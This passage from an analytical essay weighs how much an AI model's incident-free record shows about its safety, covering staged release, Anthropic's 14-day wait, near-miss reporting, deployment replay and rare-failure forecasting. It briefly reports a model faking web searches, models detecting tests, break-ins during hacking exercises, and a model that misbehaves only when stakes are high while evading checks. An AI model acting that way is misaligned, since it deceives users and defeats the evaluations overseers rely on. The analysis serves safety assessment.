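| Stable design and use | Unmet | Leading versions last about two months, and their abilities, tools and tasks change with them |
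| Failures noticed | Partly met | Companies can search their own transcripts and have published what they found, but some failures went unnoticed for months and harm outside the transcripts is hard to see |
| Ways of failing understood | Unmet | Developers can describe recurring faults and reduce some of them, but cannot predict where or how often new ones will appear |

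## What would make an AI record count for more

Although a new model's record is necessarily short, developers can get more evidence from it. Most ways of doing this come from other industries, and all of them require developers to spend time or money or to disclose information they would otherwise keep secret.

### Staged deployment

A company that is unsure of a new system can put a few copies into service and add more as long as nothing goes wrong, as makers of self-driving cars already do. This slows growth, and it is hard to know how fast to expand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates a confidence horizon, the amount of future operation over which a clean record supports a chosen level of confidence that nothing will go wrong.

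In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with some confidence, say 90%, that the system has no dangerous fault. The other 10% covers systems that will fail sooner or later, and the method assigns these the failure rate that makes the forecast worst. Suppose the company plans five times as much operation as it has completed. In the worst case, a faulty system has a 69% chance of completing the past operation without an accident and a 16% chance of doing the same in the planned operation. The clean record then raises the probability that the system is fault-free from 90% to 93%. There is also a 1% chance that the system is faulty but completes the planned operation without an accident, so the assessor can be about 94% confident that no accident will occur in that period. An assessor with a flat prior would put the chance at only one in six.

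Most of that confidence was there at the start. The table gives the prior confidence that an assessor needs in order to be 95% sure of no accident:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed | Horizon in calendar time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of the time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.32 |
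| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

The last column is shorter because a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time. Let *t* be the time so far, *h* the horizon in calendar time and *k* the multiple in the first column. Then (*t* + *h*)² = (*k* + 1)*t*², which gives

*h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t*

For *k* = 5, a year without an accident supports about 17 more months, rather than the five years it would for a fleet of constant size. Use of a popular AI product may grow even faster. If it doubles every three months, the same reasoning gives a horizon of just under eight months, however long the clean record becomes.

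The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that accidents on different trips are independent, and that no accident has happened yet. A single accident proves that the system has a fault, which removes any confidence based on its having none. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits a vehicle with a simple job on a closed site, such as a mine. For cars sold to the public, they recommend it only for the early period, because makers update the software often and nobody could be very confident that it has no faults. An assessor can instead start from confidence that the failure rate is very low, but the simple forecast then holds only for a period so short that a rate that low would make almost no difference.

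General-purpose AI models are further from meeting these assumptions. A leading version lasts about two months, its users keep finding new tasks for it, and the break-ins of 2026 make it hard to claim that such a model has no dangerous fault. The claim is more plausible for a simple barrier around the model, such as a program that blocks every payment above a fixed sum. Engineers could check that program line by line and keep it unchanged when the model changes, so its record would carry over to the next model.

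### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), he wants to slow the use of models to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait. He did not present the wait as a way to collect a safety record. But staff can watch the model do other work during that time, which raises the question of what 14 days without failures would show.

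By the rule of three, 14 days without a failure rule out failures that would happen more often than about once every five days at the same level of use. The rate per task depends on how much work the model does. Suppose that staff give it 10,000 long tasks a day and notice every failure. The last column uses 90 days, because Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days:

| How often the model fails | Chance of seeing it fail within 14 days | Within 90 days |
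|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 75% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13% | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1.4% | 9% |

A fortnight would therefore probably be long enough to reveal a failure as common as the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking exercises, which occurred in about one run in 23,500, if the tasks gave the model similar opportunities. It would probably be too short to reveal a failure that happens once in a million tasks. Staff also have to notice the failure in time, and one of those break-ins went unnoticed for seven months. If they notice only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after a fortnight with no recorded failures rises from 1 in 47,000 tasks to 1 in 4,700.

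More importantly, the model does none of the postponed work during the wait, so it has no record of doing capabilities research when it starts on the fifteenth day. Anthropic could improve on this by first giving the model a few closely watched research tasks, then gradually adding more.

The wait slows progress, which is also its purpose. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that 14-day waits throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and calculates that it would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models. The wait itself is also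 probably worth less as evidence than what staff do during it. Anthropic separately delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said this had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

### Reporting near misses

Two weeks without a recorded failure would be more convincing if someone outside the company had measured how many failures its staff catch. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They could measure *d* by planting known faults and counting how many the staff catch, but the company would have to give them access to confidential information.

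Anthropic's public proposals mainly concern serious incidents. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to disclose them publicly, an idea Lifland supports. Another proposal, according to The Decoder, would require developers to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Neither covers the minor events that make aviation's confidential reports useful. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed something closer to aviation's system, though they modeled it on software security. They wanted standard reports of flaws in AI models, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to pass each report to every developer it might concern.

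Under a scheme like NASA's, an employee who saw a model work around a restriction could report it to an independent body that cannot punish anyone. With enough reports, and a count of the tasks the models had performed, an assessor could estimate how often models come close to doing serious harm. The assessor would still have to guess how often a close call turns into a disaster.

Such a scheme would be harder to run for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed report would often reveal which one it came from. Pilots also report because the FAA then waives certain penalties. An AI researcher has no licence to lose and more reason to fear an employer than a regulator, so protection would have to come from employment law or the company's promises. A report precise enough to help other developers might also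 help an attacker defeat a safeguard. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as a near miss, which the FAA had not managed to do for helicopters near Washington.

### Frozen versions and narrow tasks

For critical uses, a customer can stay on one version of a model, since developers often let business customers keep a dated version for a while after newer ones appear. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 10,000 letters a day and checks all of them. Two months without a serious mistake would put the rate of serious mistakes below 1 in 200,000 letters, and two years with the same version would put it below 1 in 2.4 million. But the hospital would go without two years of improvements, including fixes for faults the developer already knows about, and the developer would have to keep an old model running.

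Narrowing the task also helps, because the hospital can list the kinds of letter it receives and check which of them the record covers. If the same model answered any question from the public, its inputs would be far more varied, and its record of sorting letters would be little evidence of its reliability.

Aviation regulators propose to allow machine learning in much this form. EASA's guidance covers models that stop learning before approval, so the approved version is the one that flies. Its formal proposal of November 2025 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and monitor whether the aircraft stays within them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap likewise distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, which keep changing,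 and favours starting with low-risk uses.

These proposals would make a service record easier to interpret but, like DO-178, would not require a record of any particular length. They also fit a general-purpose model badly, because nobody can list the conditions in which it will operate.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer that will not freeze its model can test the new version on conversations from the old one's use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers measured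 the same misbehaviour in real use and compared it with their forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also cover, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. Replay's forecasts of the actual rates were generally within a factor of two to five.

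The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off. It concerned the model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers may be able to remove. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly where the rates had changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

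Replay also makes it harder for models to recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each set of ordinary tests. It labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones.

The method rebuilds the exposure that a developer loses with each update, before the new model can harm users. But the researchers expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations, which is also the bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations without a failure. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations also contain few requests that use a model's new abilities.

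Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model imitate the replies of the agent's tools, using a copy of the original code. A judge model that compared each real session with its imitation mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging for ordinary coding, but it does not show that a simulator could imitate a power company's network.

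Only the developer has the private conversations, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. Forecasts made with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this, so a customer who freezes a model version should freeze those instructions as well.

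### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in any practical test. Their method uses the fact that a model's replies are partly random, so a request that the model refuses today may succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a bad reply to a particular request its elicitation probability, *p*. Even when a test produces no bad replies, the highest values of *p* show how close the model came to giving one.

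They convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score usually falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. In this example, with invented numbers, each tenfold increase in requests reduces −ln *p* by a third:

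| Number of requests | Chance of a bad reply to the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The forecast shows that a million requests would probably include one that often gets an unsafe response, but an assessor who saw only the test would think the model very safe.

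To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four Claude models, they used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The researchers extrapolated at most a thousandfold, and only to requests of the same kind as those in the test.

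A later test was less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. The line cannot reflect a dangerous kind of request that is too rare to appear in the test.

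Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version typically cut it by a factor of about three. The idea is promising, but the largest improvements came on artificial tasks.

Other work makes rare failures easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correcting for the alteration by weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The same number of replies from the unaltered model would have only a 5% chance of including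 such a failure. Rare failures matter when a model is asked the same question many times. One small model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of dangerous questions when the researchers asked each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they asked each 10,000 times.

The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely have for leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It searches in steps for prompts that produce increasingly long or repetitive output, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. As few as 200 queries can be enough. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are for comparing models, not for estimating how often failures happen in real use.

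### The condition still missing

None of these measures explains how the models fail. A forecast of rare failures from common ones assumes that both have similar causes, much as Aloha's inspection schedule assumed that cracks would appear one at a time. Extrapolating further cannot test that assumption. A model that behaves badly only when it judges the stakes to be high could go through a staged release, a 14-day wait and a million replayed conversations without a failure or even a near miss to report.

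Until researchers can explain such behaviour, developers can limit the damage it could do by putting a barrier around the model. The barrier has to work even if the model tries to get around it, and the model's good behaviour in ordinary use is no evidence that the barrier would work then.
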